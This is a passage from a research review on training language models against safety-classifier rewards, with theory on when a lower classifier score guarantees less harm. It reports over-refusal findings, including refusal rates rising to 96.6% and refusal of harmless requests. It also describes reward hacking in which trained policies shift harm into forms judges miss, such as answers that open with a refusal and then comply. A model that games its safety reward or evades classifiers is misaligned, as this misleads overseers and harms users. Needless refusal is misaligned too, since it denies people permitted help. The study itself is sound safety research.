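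Passed harm usually fell more slowly than other harm. In the main Llama run, total harm dropped from 10.3% to 3.0% of responses to harmful requests. Passed harm dropped by 64% and all other harm by 72%, so passed harm's share of the total rose from 14% to 18%. In the second run, its share rose from 12.5% to 32%, although the amount of passed harm fell.

The policies moved far from the base policy during training, so closeness to it doesn't explain the good result. At β = 0.001, the median KL divergence at the end of training was 0.27 to 0.40 per token, or 27 to 40 over a 100-token response. In the three-response example, a divergence of 3.35 was enough for 92% harm. A likelier explanation is that the harm the classifiers missed was similar to the harm they caught, though the experiment did not test this separately.

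### Rounding the same judge's score raised passed harm

When Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's probability to 0 or 1, passed harm on Llama rose by 1.5 points in one run and 1.7 in the other. Both increases were significant by Qwen3Guard's labels, and passed harm also rose in both runs by gpt-oss's labels. Lee and colleagues call a significant increase in passed harm "escape", because the policy shifts harm to where the judge does not detect it.

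The problem would not have shown up on HarmBench, where the rate fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. Total harm in the training responses also fell, from 17.1% to 16.5% in the first run and from 19.5% to 12.4% in the second. The policies became somewhat safer overall but produced more of the harm that Jev misses.

One reason a rounded reward works less well is that it often gives every response in a group the same value. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, calculate how often a group provides a useful contrast. If the policy responds safely to a prompt with probability p, the probability that G responses include both safe and unsafe ones is

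1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The chance that a group of eight responses receives mixed rewards is 99% when the probability of a safe response, p, is 0.5, but only 8% when p is 0.99 or 0.01. At p = 0.01, the policy is nearly always unsafe and has the most to learn. In the runs by Lee and colleagues, 92% of Llama's groups on harmful requests had eight identical rewards under the rounded reward, compared with 70–75% under the probability reward.

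Lee and colleagues also note that rewards vary more within the remaining groups after rounding, with a standard deviation of about 0.41 instead of 0.06. This probably matters little, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A more plausible cause is that rounding removes small differences among responses that pass. Suppose a group contains seven refusals with a harm probability of 0.01 and one harmful answer with 0.05. Under the probability reward, the harmful answer gets an advantage of about −2.6, so training makes it less likely. After rounding, all eight responses earn the same reward, so the group has no effect on training. The probability reward can therefore reduce even harm that the judge passes, if the judge tends to give such harm a slightly higher harm probability than refusals.

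The two significant increases are only narrow evidence against rounding. Lee and colleagues did not try the rounded Jev reward on Qwen, where using GPT-4o mini's yes/no verdicts as the reward was followed by slightly less passed harm, as measured by both references. On Llama, when the prompts were later split by subject, the increase came mainly from medical and mental-health requests, where passed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points. On all other requests it rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points, which was not significant. As measured by the gpt-oss judge, passed harm did not change significantly on the health requests, so the finding depends heavily on how Qwen3Guard labels health advice.

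### An open classifier divided the reference judges

Lee and colleagues also replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, and kept the probability reward. Passed harm was near zero by Qwen3Guard's labels and did not change during training, but by gpt-oss's labels it rose in both runs, significantly in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%.

Most of the responses behind that increase begin with a refusal and then provide what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses from late in training as unsafe. If gpt-oss's labels are correct, the policy learned a format that neither WildGuard nor the primary reference reliably flags as unsafe. No person checked these responses, so it is unclear which reference judge is more accurate on them.

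Even by gpt-oss's labels, total harm fell sharply. Dividing passed harm by its share of all harm gives a total of about 9.8% early in that run and 3.0% late in it, while the share rose from a tenth to two thirds. The held-out benchmarks also gave conflicting results. HarmBench improved to 4.0% and 6.3% in the two runs, but the average harm score on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031.

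### Different judges miss the same responses

A second judge is a good check on the first only if it makes different errors. Before training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on a public set of human-labelled responses. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed about three.

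Stronger language models also missed nearly all of the harmful responses from the trained policies that Jev had confidently passed. Human labelling, described below, identified 10 such responses. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only the same one. The stronger models were more useful where Jev was unsure. In those cases, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful responses, though it also flagged 26% of the harmless ones.

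Raising Jev's confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 cut the confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful responses, but it would send 63% of all responses to a second judge. Switching to a new version of Jev did not help, as it produced 29 confident misses compared with the old version's 30.

### The human audit

Two annotators labelled 200 responses for the audit, all from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward. Lee and colleagues chose many of the responses because the judges had disagreed about them. Jev had confidently passed 60 responses that Qwen3Guard had classified as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for 13.3% of these (95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). Among responses that both judges classified as safe, an estimated 0.1% were harmful.

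By this measure, the reference judges overstated the amount of confidently passed harm seven- to ninefold. Based on Qwen3Guard's labels, passed harm made up about 1% of responses to harmful requests late in these two runs. If only one in nine of those responses is harmful, the true figure is closer to 0.1%. That estimate is rough because it rests on 18 audited responses that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe.

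The annotators often disagreed about the difficult cases. They gave different labels to only 29 of the 200 responses, but two people will agree on most labels by chance when nearly everything is harmless. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21. When the annotators disagreed, one designated annotator's label became the final one. Counting a response as harmful if either annotator labeled it harmful raises the 13.3% figure to 33.3%, and requiring both to do so lowers it to zero.

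The audit also leaves open whether passed harm fell, because it includes no responses from early in training. Qwen3Guard's labels show a fall, but its scores also differ from actual harm, and that difference may change as the policy's writing changes. Human labels for a sample of responses from the first 50 steps would have made the comparison possible.

The study has other limits. It covers two small models, trained with low-rank adapters instead of full updates, and most settings had two runs. Results also varied greatly within a run. With GPT-4o mini's verdict as the reward, one Llama policy answered 73% of HarmBench requests harmfully after 100 steps and 1.7% after 200. Lee and colleagues fixed in advance only the rule for choosing the confidence threshold, so their test for escape still needs confirmation on new runs.

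### Refusals and lost helpfulness

The probability reward made answers worse on ordinary requests. With gpt-oss as the judge, the trained Llama policies' answers beat the base policy's on only 23% and 34% of 805 general instructions. For Qwen, the figures were 17% and 20%. The answers were also much shorter, averaging 183 and 283 tokens for Llama, down from 444. Adding a reward for helpfulness on harmless prompts raised Llama's win rates to 59% and 53% without weakening its safety, and raised Qwen's win rates to 44% and 47%.

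Over-refusal was less predictable, even though every version of the reward penalized refusals on harmless prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the probability reward raised Qwen's refusal rate from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in the other. The same reward lowered Llama's rate from 29% to 26% in one run and 16% in the other. One Qwen run that included the helpfulness term still refused 70% of these requests.

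Chen and colleagues also found over-refusal after plain GRPO. Harmful answers from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with eight billion parameters fell from 52% to 19% of HarmBench requests, but its refusals of safe prompts from XSTest, another over-refusal test, rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. Safety did not always improve. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 32% on StrongREJECT, although it fell from 38% to 33% on HarmBench.

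Chen and colleagues then added written safe responses to the training as direct examples for harmful requests, so the policy could still learn when every response in a group was unsafe. On harmless requests, they rewarded usefulness and honesty along with safety and penalized movement away from the original model. Over-refusal in the DeepSeek model fell back to 0.4%, and its HarmBench rate was 21%, close to that of plain GRPO. Because the training included direct examples, the gain cannot be credited to the classifier reward alone.

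A reward with no term for usefulness produces the clearest failures. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* trained a four-billion-parameter model on the binary reward alone. Two other judges rated the model 99.7% and 100% safe, but its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. At that rate, it must also have refused many of the 210 harmless prompts among the 2,210 in the test.

### Training a model to suit its filter

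Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training should account for the filter that often screens a deployed model's responses. Let t be the probability of harm that the classifier gives a response, and u the response's usefulness. If the filter shows the response, its expected value is u − t. If the filter blocks it, the user loses λ whenever the response was safe, so the expected value is −(1 − t)λ. For a fixed u, a response's value falls as t approaches the filter's threshold from below, then rises as t increases beyond it. Borderline responses are worth the least because the filter is most likely to be wrong about them.

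Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards the policy for staying away from the filter's threshold. The reward is u − t when t is below 0.5 and u + t when it is above, where u is the usefulness score and t is the filter's harm score. A blatantly harmful response can therefore get a higher reward than a borderline one, on the assumption that the filter will catch it. If two responses are equally useful, the formula even gives a blatantly harmful one (t = 1) a higher reward than a perfectly safe one (t = 0), u + 1 compared with u. In practice, the usefulness score may have outweighed this difference.

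Ball and Haupt trained four models with Llama Guard 2 as the classifier and a separate reward model for usefulness. GPT-4.1 then rated the output of the whole system, filter included, for harm on a scale from 0 to 3. Average harm fell for every model:

- from 0.27 to 0.17 for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters
- from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion
- from 0.07 to 0.04 for Gemma 2 with 9 billion
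- from 0.14 to 0.03 for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion

Helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by 0.13 for the smallest model and changed by at most 0.05 for the others.

Ball and Haupt also removed the usefulness score and rewarded only confident classifications, whether safe or unsafe. The three larger models did about as well as before. The smallest began to refuse nearly everything, which lowered its harm score to 0.01 and its helpfulness score from 2.13 to 1.40, where 1 is a flat refusal. Ball and Haupt suspect it was too small to learn anything better.

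Another variant relied on the filter to catch harmful answers. It rewarded openly harmful answers to harmful requests so that the filter could recognize them more easily. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the filter blocked 305 of 1,000 responses, up from 33, but it also let more harm through, and the harm score rose from 0.14 to 0.27. One answer that passed offered tips for cheating in a mathematics exam.

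The argument for Boundary Guidance assumes that t is an accurate probability, so that a response with t close to 0 is almost certainly safe. The confident misses in the study by Lee and colleagues violate this assumption, and moving away from the threshold does not remove them. The evaluation used no human labels, and GPT-4.1 provided the only measure of harm. The scores also describe a filtered system, so they do not show how harmful the policy would be without its filter.

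### What laboratories have reported

Several developers have published accounts of training against automated safety scores. In an early one from OpenAI, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues divided a written policy into simple statements about a response, such as whether it refuses, apologizes or criticizes the user. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the method added a weighted sum of these probabilities to an ordinary helpfulness reward. Mu and colleagues chose the weights so that the total would rank an ideal response above a slightly flawed one, and a slightly flawed one above a forbidden one.

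When a policy was trained with the first version of a reward model based on human safety labels, it got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the comparisons for harmless prompts included a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The safety data that caused this failure made up 1% of the reward model's training set.

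After correcting the data, Mu and colleagues compared three policies. Researchers on the team rated responses without knowing which policy had written them:

| Training | Free of unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels added | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based reward added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The size of the measured improvement depended on the grader. On real user conversations, the share of safe responses rose from 69% to 96% when Mu and colleagues graded them with the same rules that had supplied the reward. When Llama Guard 2, which was not used in training, graded the responses, the share rose from 86% to 95%. The gain was nearly three times as large under the rules used for the reward. Part of the difference may reflect different definitions of safety, since the two graders already disagreed about the model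 trained without the rules.

OpenAI later used a graded safety score to train GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward of h · s, where h is the response's helpfulness score and s is its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A response that clearly violates the written policy has s = 0 and gets no reward. A refusal that includes an explanation and safe alternatives can score well, because h includes indirect help.

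Multiplying the helpfulness score h by the safety score s discourages refusing everything, but it can also reward missed harm more than refusal. Suppose a detailed harmful answer has h = 0.9 and a polite refusal has h = 0.5 and s = 1. If the safety model recognizes the harm and gives the harmful answer s = 0, the refusal scores 0.5 and the harmful answer scores 0. If it misses the harm and gives s = 1, the harmful answer scores 0.9, still against 0.5 for the refusal. In the three-response example, missed harm became dominant with an advantage of only 0.03. Adding helpfulness to a safety reward may therefore reduce over-refusal while making the classifier's misses more dangerous.

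Yuan and colleagues checked the result with outside reviewers, who judged responses to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. In a controlled experiment, reviewers rated 90% of responses safe after the new training, compared with 87% after training that rewarded correct refusals. They also found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's responses safe, compared with 85% for the earlier model o3, but those two models differ in many other ways. Neither comparison includes a model without safety training, so the figures show which of the two safety rewards worked better but not how much harm either removed.

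The Qwen Team's hybrid reward has a similar weakness. A response that the guard model labels unsafe earns at most −10, a refusal earns at most −5, and any other response earns its full helpfulness score. A harmful answer that the guard misses therefore earns more than a refusal whenever its helpfulness score is above −5. Training with the hybrid reward reduced refusals from 12.9% to 5.3%. The team measured safety with two classifiers it had not trained against. The share of responses rated safe rose from 64.7% to 98.1% according to WildGuard, and from 47.5% to 86.5% according to a large Qwen model. After training, WildGuard still rated 1.9% of responses unsafe, and the large Qwen model 13.5%. The large Qwen model may be stricter, or it may recognize harm that the smaller classifiers miss. Only human labels could show which explanation is right.

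Another approach changes the prompts during training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) trains one model to play both an attacker, which rewrites requests to get past its defences, and a defender, which responds to them. A reward model or classifier determines which role wins each round. The attacker can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, which discourages blanket refusals. Across five models and 14 benchmarks, the method reduced attack success by up to 95%.

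Liu and colleagues prove that if neither player can improve by changing strategy, the defender's response to every prompt has a reward of at least zero. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always earns zero, so a defender with a negative reward on some prompt could do better by refusing. The guarantee applies to actual harm only if the reward model's verdict is correct. Self-play can find prompts that the training set lacked, but it cannot find harmful answers that the classifier calls safe. Those answers count as wins for the defender, so the attacker has no reason to look for them.

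### Which results include an independent measure of harm?

Evaluating with a different classifier is better than reusing the one that supplied the reward, but the shared misses show that two classifiers can fail in similar ways. The table separates automated checks from human ones.

| Study | Source of the safety reward | Other automated judges | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Jev, WildGuard or GPT-4o mini | Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss, benchmark graders | Late responses from two runs |
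| Chen and colleagues | General reward model | Llama Guard 3, GPT-6 | Results for one model, before and after training |
| Ball and Haupt | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-4.1 | None |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard, a large Qwen model | None |
| Mu and colleagues | Graded rules | Moderation model, Llama Guard 2 | Blind ratings by the research team |
| Yuan and colleagues | Safety reward model | A reasoning model | Outside reviewers |

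The results from human annotators are mostly encouraging. For the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by Chen and colleagues, annotators put the average of the harmful-answer and over-refusal rates at 19.8% before training and 1.9% after, almost the same as Llama Guard 3's figures. The audit by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found a seven- to ninefold overstatement. That audit concentrated on responses that judges had disagreed about, while an average over whole benchmarks covers mostly easier cases. A classifier can therefore estimate the overall harm rate well and still be unreliable about the harm that remains after training against a similar classifier.

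None of the six studies reports both human-labelled harm and the training classifier's average score at the start and end of a run. Calculating the gap drift, D₁ − D₀, requires all four numbers, so its size in real safety training is still unknown.

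## What relation between score and harm would guarantee that improving one improves the other?

A better score guarantees less harm only if the harm score C falls by more than the proxy-target gap D grows. A consistency condition is an assumption about the classifier, or about the policies it scores, that ensures this. The most demanding conditions cover every possible policy, and ordinary classifier errors violate them. The least demanding condition covers only the two policies being compared and nearly assumes the conclusion. The conditions below are ordered roughly from most to least demanding.

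### The score puts all policies in the same order as harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is safe to optimize regardless of the path training takes. They call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the rewards rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. For a safety classifier, this means that one policy in the set has a lower harm score C than another but a higher true harm rate H. If no such pair exists, the score is unhackable, and improving it within the set cannot raise harm.

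Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. If one reward is trivial, it gives every policy the same value, so no change of policy can raise one reward while lowering the other. But a trivial reward also gives no basis for choosing between policies. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order, including ties. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only unhackable pairs over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose their outputs at random.

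For a model that gives one response to each prompt, the proof is short. Suppose score and harm are unhackable and neither is trivial. Some policy must be best on both measures, since otherwise the least harmful policy and the best-scoring one would form a reversed pair. By the same argument, some policy is worst on both. If we use the worst policy with probability λ and the best one otherwise, harm and score both rise steadily with λ. For any other policy π, one value of λ gives a mixture that matches π's harm, and one value gives a mixture that matches its score. If the two values differed, a mixture with λ halfway between them would have more harm than π and a lower harm score, or less harm and a higher one. So the two values are always equal, and harm and score rank all policies in the same order.

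Equivalence is a severe demand. In this one-response setting it holds exactly when

c(x, y) = a · h(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0,

where b may depend on the prompt but not on the response. Averaging gives C = a · H plus a constant that no policy can change. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the general rule for tasks with many steps, which also allows some ways of moving reward between steps or between possible next states. With one prompt and one response, only the scaling a and the offset b remain.

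Since h is 0 or 1, all harmless responses to a prompt must have the same score, and all harmful ones must score higher by the same amount a. Graded classifiers don't behave like this. Suppose one refusal scores 0.03 and another 0.01, and an overtly harmful answer scores 0.95. A policy that always gives the first refusal has C = 3% and no harm. A policy that gives the second refusal 99% of the time and the harmful answer 1% of the time has C = 1.9% and a harm rate of 1%. An auditor can therefore refute equivalence by finding two harmless responses to the same prompt with different scores, but can confirm it only by checking every possible response.

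### What changes when fewer policies count

The theorem may no longer apply if we exclude policies that training would never produce, depending on the shape of the remaining set.

If the set contains some policy together with all policies sufficiently close to it, the only unhackable pairs are still the trivial or equivalent ones. Skalse and colleagues show that this condition holds for the set of policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed distance of the best, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies. It also holds for the set of policies within any positive KL divergence of the base policy, provided the base policy gives every response some probability. So a KL limit does not rule out reversals, though it can make them smaller or harder to reach.

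For a finite set of policies, however, if at least two behave differently, any true reward has some proxy that is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot earns one point for each of three rooms it cleans. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the order of two fixed cleaning plans, because the uncounted kitchen is worth no more than either counted room. A proxy that counts only the attic can reverse the order, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The two-room proxy becomes hackable too once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing averages half a point on both the proxy and the true reward, while one that always cleans just the kitchen earns zero on the proxy and one point on the true reward.

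A score may or may not be hackable on an infinite set of policies that contains no such neighbourhood. Suppose policy P has 0% harm and a 0% score, Q has 10% harm and a 20% score, and R has 50% harm and a 20% score. The score is unhackable on the set made up of P and all mixtures of Q and R. It becomes hackable when the mixtures of P and R are added, because one part P to nine parts R has a better score than Q (18% against 20%) but more harm (45% against 10%). The policies that a neural network can express probably contain no such neighbourhood, because the network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. If so, the theorem doesn't determine whether the classifier's score is hackable.

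The result for finite sets also has limited practical use. It shows that some unhackable proxy exists, but the classifier being used may not be one. A developer checking the classifier on ten saved versions of a model would need to know the harm rate of all ten, and could then pick the safest without using the classifier.

Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". It treats a reversal of a hundredth of a point the same as a reversal of ninety points, and it includes policies that training is very unlikely to reach. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend validating any policy trained on one before deploying it. That recommendation is better supported than any prediction that such training will fail. Jev's graded score is hackable in the same way as the refusals above, yet passed harm fell in nearly every run in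 which Lee and colleagues used it as the reward.

### A limit on the gap for every policy

A second approach tolerates errors but limits their size. Suppose the gap D lies between −ε and ε for every policy under consideration. Between any two of them the gap can then grow by at most 2ε, so

H₁ − H₀ ≤ (C₁ − C₀) + 2ε.

If the score falls by more than 2ε, harm must fall. With ε at three percentage points, a drop in the score from 12% to 4% guarantees that harm falls by at least two points. The factor of two is necessary because harm may start ε below the score and end ε above it, in which case a drop of exactly 2ε in the score leaves harm unchanged.

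The rule is hard to apply because ε must bound the gap for every policy. Suppose each prompt has at least one harmful response that the classifier scores below 0.5. A policy that always gave those responses would have a gap above 0.5, so 2ε would exceed 1. The rule requires the score to fall by more than 2ε, but the score can't fall by more than 1. The rule therefore guarantees nothing for such a classifier, however rare those responses are in practice.

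The rule is useful only for a smaller set of policies. For a classifier that returns 0 or 1, D equals passed harm minus false alarms, so the gap stays within ε if both stay below ε. But this assumes that no policy reached in training will produce much passed harm, and limiting passed harm was a large part of the original problem.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, use the same arithmetic to choose among ready-made responses, without any training. Their system scores each candidate, including a safe refusal, for helpfulness and risk. It then picks the most helpful random mixture of candidates whose extra risk, meaning its expected risk minus the refusal's, is at most a budget T. Their theorem states that if every measured risk score is within ε of the true one, a mixture with measured extra risk of at most T − 2ε has true extra risk of at most T. This holds because extra risk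 is the difference between two scores, each off by at most ε, and averaging over the mixture cannot make the error larger than 2ε.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh call ε a "sensor tolerance". They suggest estimating it by querying the scorer repeatedly, by paraphrasing, or from held-out human judgments, and taking a high quantile of the variation. But repeated queries measure only how much a scorer's output varies on the same input, so a classifier that gives the same low score to a disguised harmful answer every time would appear to have a tolerance near zero. A high quantile is also weaker than the maximum the theorem requires, and selection may favour the responses beyond the quantile.

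The paper's data suggest how large the classifier's error, ε, can be. Llama Guard 3 agreed with human labels on 75.1% of 7,040 responses to unsafe requests, and it missed 903 of the 2,139 harmful ones. Risk scores in the theorem are logarithms of probabilities, so they have no lower limit. If a harmful response has a true score of 0 and the classifier gives it a 1% probability of being unsafe, the error is log 100, or about 4.6. Under the theorem, the budget would then have to be 9.2 lower. The main experiment with Llama Guard used a budget of −2.

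In practice the method tolerated random errors well. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores raised the rate of harmful selections only from 15.5% to 15.8%. Independent noise tends to cancel across candidates and prompts, but errors from a shared blind spot would not. The condition could be checked here because each prompt had 16 fixed candidates and people had labelled all of them, whereas a policy in training keeps writing new candidates that would also need labels.

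### Why ranking single responses correctly is not enough

Researchers usually test reward models on how well they rank pairs of responses. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) defines accuracy as the share of test pairs that the learned reward ranks the same way as the true reward. Even perfect accuracy would not make the learned reward safe to optimize.

If harm has degrees, a score can rank responses perfectly and still improve while average harm rises. Suppose three responses have severities of 0, 0.4 and 1, and harm scores of 0, 0.8 and 1. A policy that always gives the middle response has an average severity of 0.4 and an average score of 0.8. A policy that gives the two extremes equally often averages 0.5 on both, so switching to it lowers the score but increases harm. This can happen because averages depend on the sizes of the differences between responses, while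 a ranking fixes only their order. A model might make this switch by replacing cautious partial answers to borderline requests with refusals half the time and full compliance the rest.

The problem remains when harm is yes-or-no. In the version of the earlier three-response example where refusals score 0.03, missed answers 0.06 and overt answers 0.95, both harmful kinds earn less reward than refusals. The base policy has 30% harm and C = 28.8%, while a policy that gives only missed answers has 100% harm and C = 6%.

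This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that reward hacking requires a pair of responses in the wrong order. That finding concerned the ideal trained policy, which multiplies the probability of each response by a weight w(y) proportional to exp(−c(y)/β). For that policy, a correct ranking on each prompt is enough. On any one prompt, the change in harm equals the covariance of w and h under the base policy, which is half the average of

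(w(y) − w(y′)) · (h(y) − h(y′))

over independent pairs of responses. If the ranking is correct, the more harmful response of a pair never has the larger weight, so no term is positive and harm cannot rise. The guarantee depends on training that reweights each prompt's responses strictly by score. A real model might find it easier to learn to disguise all its harmful answers than to learn to refuse.

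The score can also improve while harm rises if the classifier scores harmful answers to some prompts higher than harmful answers to others. Suppose half the requests concern hacking and half concern medicine. The classifier scores harmful hacking answers 0.9, harmful medical answers 0.6 and all harmless answers 0, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every answer correctly. A policy that answers 10% of the hacking requests harmfully and none of the medical ones has C = 4.5% and H = 5%. A policy that instead answers 14% of the medical requests harmfully and none of the hacking ones has a lower C, 4.2%, but a higher H, 7%.

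Developers routinely check a ranking on sampled pairs of responses, which is easy to do. But a sample from the base policy contains few of the rare responses that matter most after training. Even if every sampled pair were ranked correctly, the result would support the guarantee only for a policy close to the ideal one.

### A safety surrogate that improves as the policy becomes unsafe

A score can also mislead when every label is correct. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) studies agents in small grid worlds, where a known rule marks each action as safe or unsafe. The deployed agent always takes its most probable action, so the paper defines an agent as safe if that action is safe in every state where an unsafe action exists. This yes-or-no test provides no gradient for training, so training uses a surrogate, the total probability of all safe actions.

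Suppose a state has two safe actions and one unsafe action. A policy that gives the safe actions probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one 0.40 has a surrogate of 0.60, and its most likely action is safe. If the probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the surrogate improves to 0.61 because the total probability of the safe actions rises, but the unsafe action is now the most likely because the leading safe action has dropped below it.

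Anisimov and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a minimum surrogate score. If a state has M safe actions, the most probable action must be safe whenever the surrogate exceeds M/(1 + M). The safe actions then have an average probability above 1/(1 + M), while the unsafe ones together have less than 1/(1 + M), so the most probable safe action is more likely than any unsafe one. In the example, the threshold is two thirds, which neither policy reaches. A score can therefore guarantee safety above a threshold even though improvements below it don't guarantee greater safety.

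The threshold is already 99% with only 99 safe responses, so it is of little use for a language model that can phrase a refusal in thousands of ways. The mismatch behind the example could still matter, because a developer might measure C on randomly sampled responses and then deploy the model so that it always picks its most probable words, which is a different policy from the one measured.

### Calibration on the base policy

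Calibration is a weaker requirement on individual scores. A classifier is calibrated on the base policy if, among the base policy's responses with score s, a fraction s is truly harmful. Averaging over all scores gives C₀ = H₀, so a calibrated classifier has no gap on the base policy. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) uses the corresponding definition of calibration for rewards, with "good" in place of "harmful".

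Training can break a classifier's calibration, because calibration depends on the mix of responses at each score, and training can change that mix. Suppose half of the base policy's responses score 0.1, and a tenth of those are harmful, while the other half score 0.5, and half of those are harmful. The average score is 0.3 and the harm rate is 30%. Training then moves every response to a score of 0.1. If a tenth of the responses at that score are still harmful, the harm rate falls to 10%. But if the new responses are mostly of the kind the classifier underrates, the harm rate could rise to 40% even though the average score falls to 0.1.

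Here too the ideal policy behaves better. It multiplies all responses to a prompt that have the same score by the same factor, so the harmful share at each score stays the same. A classifier that is calibrated separately on every prompt therefore remains calibrated, and harm falls exactly as much as the score. Calibration on average over prompts isn't enough. Consider two equally common prompts:

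- On the first, half the responses score 0 and half score 0.2, and none are harmful.
- On the second, half score 0.2, of which 40% are harmful, and half score 0.9, of which 90% are harmful.

Across the two prompts, a fifth of the responses that score 0.2 are harmful, so the classifier is calibrated, and the harm rate H and the mean score C are both 32.5%. Strong training moves the first prompt's responses to 0 and the second's to 0.2. C falls to 10%, but H falls only to 20%. This ten-point gap opens even though the classifier has not changed and the training is ideal.

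Jiang and colleagues also want calibration because it provides a better graded signal for training. They argue that guard classifiers usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and that judges that reason before answering give probabilities that are too flat. Their reward model learns from pairs of stricter and more lenient safety rules applied to the same conversation, which trains it to reflect how serious a violation is. This may well help a policy learn, and it is consistent with Lee and colleagues getting better results on Llama with graded scores than with rounded ones. But the method gives no guarantee about the responses the trained policy writes.

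Calibration is one of the easiest conditions to check because a developer can test it before training, by labelling a sample of the base policy's responses and comparing harm with score in each score range. But the result goes out of date as training changes the policy.

### Bounded gap drift between two policies

The last condition drops every claim about single responses and about policies that nobody intends to use. It requires only that, between the base policy and the trained policy, the gap grows by at most some amount η:

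D₁ − D₀ ≤ η.

If the gap grows by at most η, harm falls whenever the score falls by more than η. In the earlier change identity, C₁ − C₀ is then below −η and D₁ − D₀ is at most η, so their sum is negative. No weaker condition can work, because harm falls only when the gap grows by less than the score falls. A uniform bound implies this condition with η = 2ε.

For a classifier that returns 0 or 1, the drift equals the increase in passed harm plus the decrease in false alarms. Suppose 5% of the base policy's responses are caught harm, 2% are passed harm and 5% are false alarms. If training removes only the false alarms, C drops from 10% to 5% while H stays at 7%. The gap H − C grows by five points, which cancels the whole improvement in C, even though passed harm hasn't increased. A better score may therefore mean only that the model writes fewer harmless responses that the classifier flags.

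Checking this condition takes human labels, or some other independent measure of harm, on responses from both policies.

### When does a proxy help to learn the true preference?

In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, later published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024) give conditions that sound similar but answer a different question. They ask when a developer with many cheap preference labels and a few expert ones can use the cheap labels to reduce the number of expert labels needed to learn the policy that the experts would want. In their example, student doctors supply the cheap labels and an experienced doctor supplies the expert ones.

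Let the true policy be the ideal policy under the experts' reward, and the proxy policy the ideal one under the cheap reward. Four conditions together are sufficient:

- The two policies group prompts in the same way. Two prompts get the same distribution of responses from the true policy exactly when they get the same distribution from the proxy policy.
- Every distribution of responses that the true policy uses for some prompt also appears somewhere in the proxy policy.
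- A small set of numbers is enough to describe all these distributions.
- Prompts that the proxy policy treats almost alike also get similar treatment from the true policy.

Under these conditions, the true policy equals the proxy policy plus a small correction. The model can learn from the cheap proxy data how to group prompts and write responses, and it needs expert labels only to learn which response belongs to which group. In a mild case from the paper's poster, the proxy policy is a blurred version of the true one, made by dividing the true policy's log-probabilities by five and then normalizing. Zhu and colleagues also use the conditions to guide the choice of annotators. Student doctors could plausibly meet the conditions, but crowd workers without medical training probably could not.

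These conditions do not make the proxy safe to optimize on its own. Suppose a proxy policy complies with every dangerous request and refuses every harmless one. It still groups prompts correctly, uses the same two kinds of response as the true policy, and satisfies the other two conditions. A few expert labels would reveal that the responses are swapped, so the proxy is very useful for learning, but training on its reward alone would produce the most harmful policy available. Zhu and colleagues note that without any true preference data, even unlimited proxy data leads at best to the optimal proxy policy.

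For safety training, their result therefore supports collecting some careful human labels and using them to correct the model. It does not show whether a lower classifier score means less harm.

### Are the strong conditions unrealistic and the weak one circular?

The case against the strong conditions is convincing, and a short audit would show that a real classifier doesn't meet them. Equivalence fails if two refusals of the same request receive different scores. A uniform bound over all policies is vacuous if every prompt has at least one response that the classifier clearly misjudges as safe.

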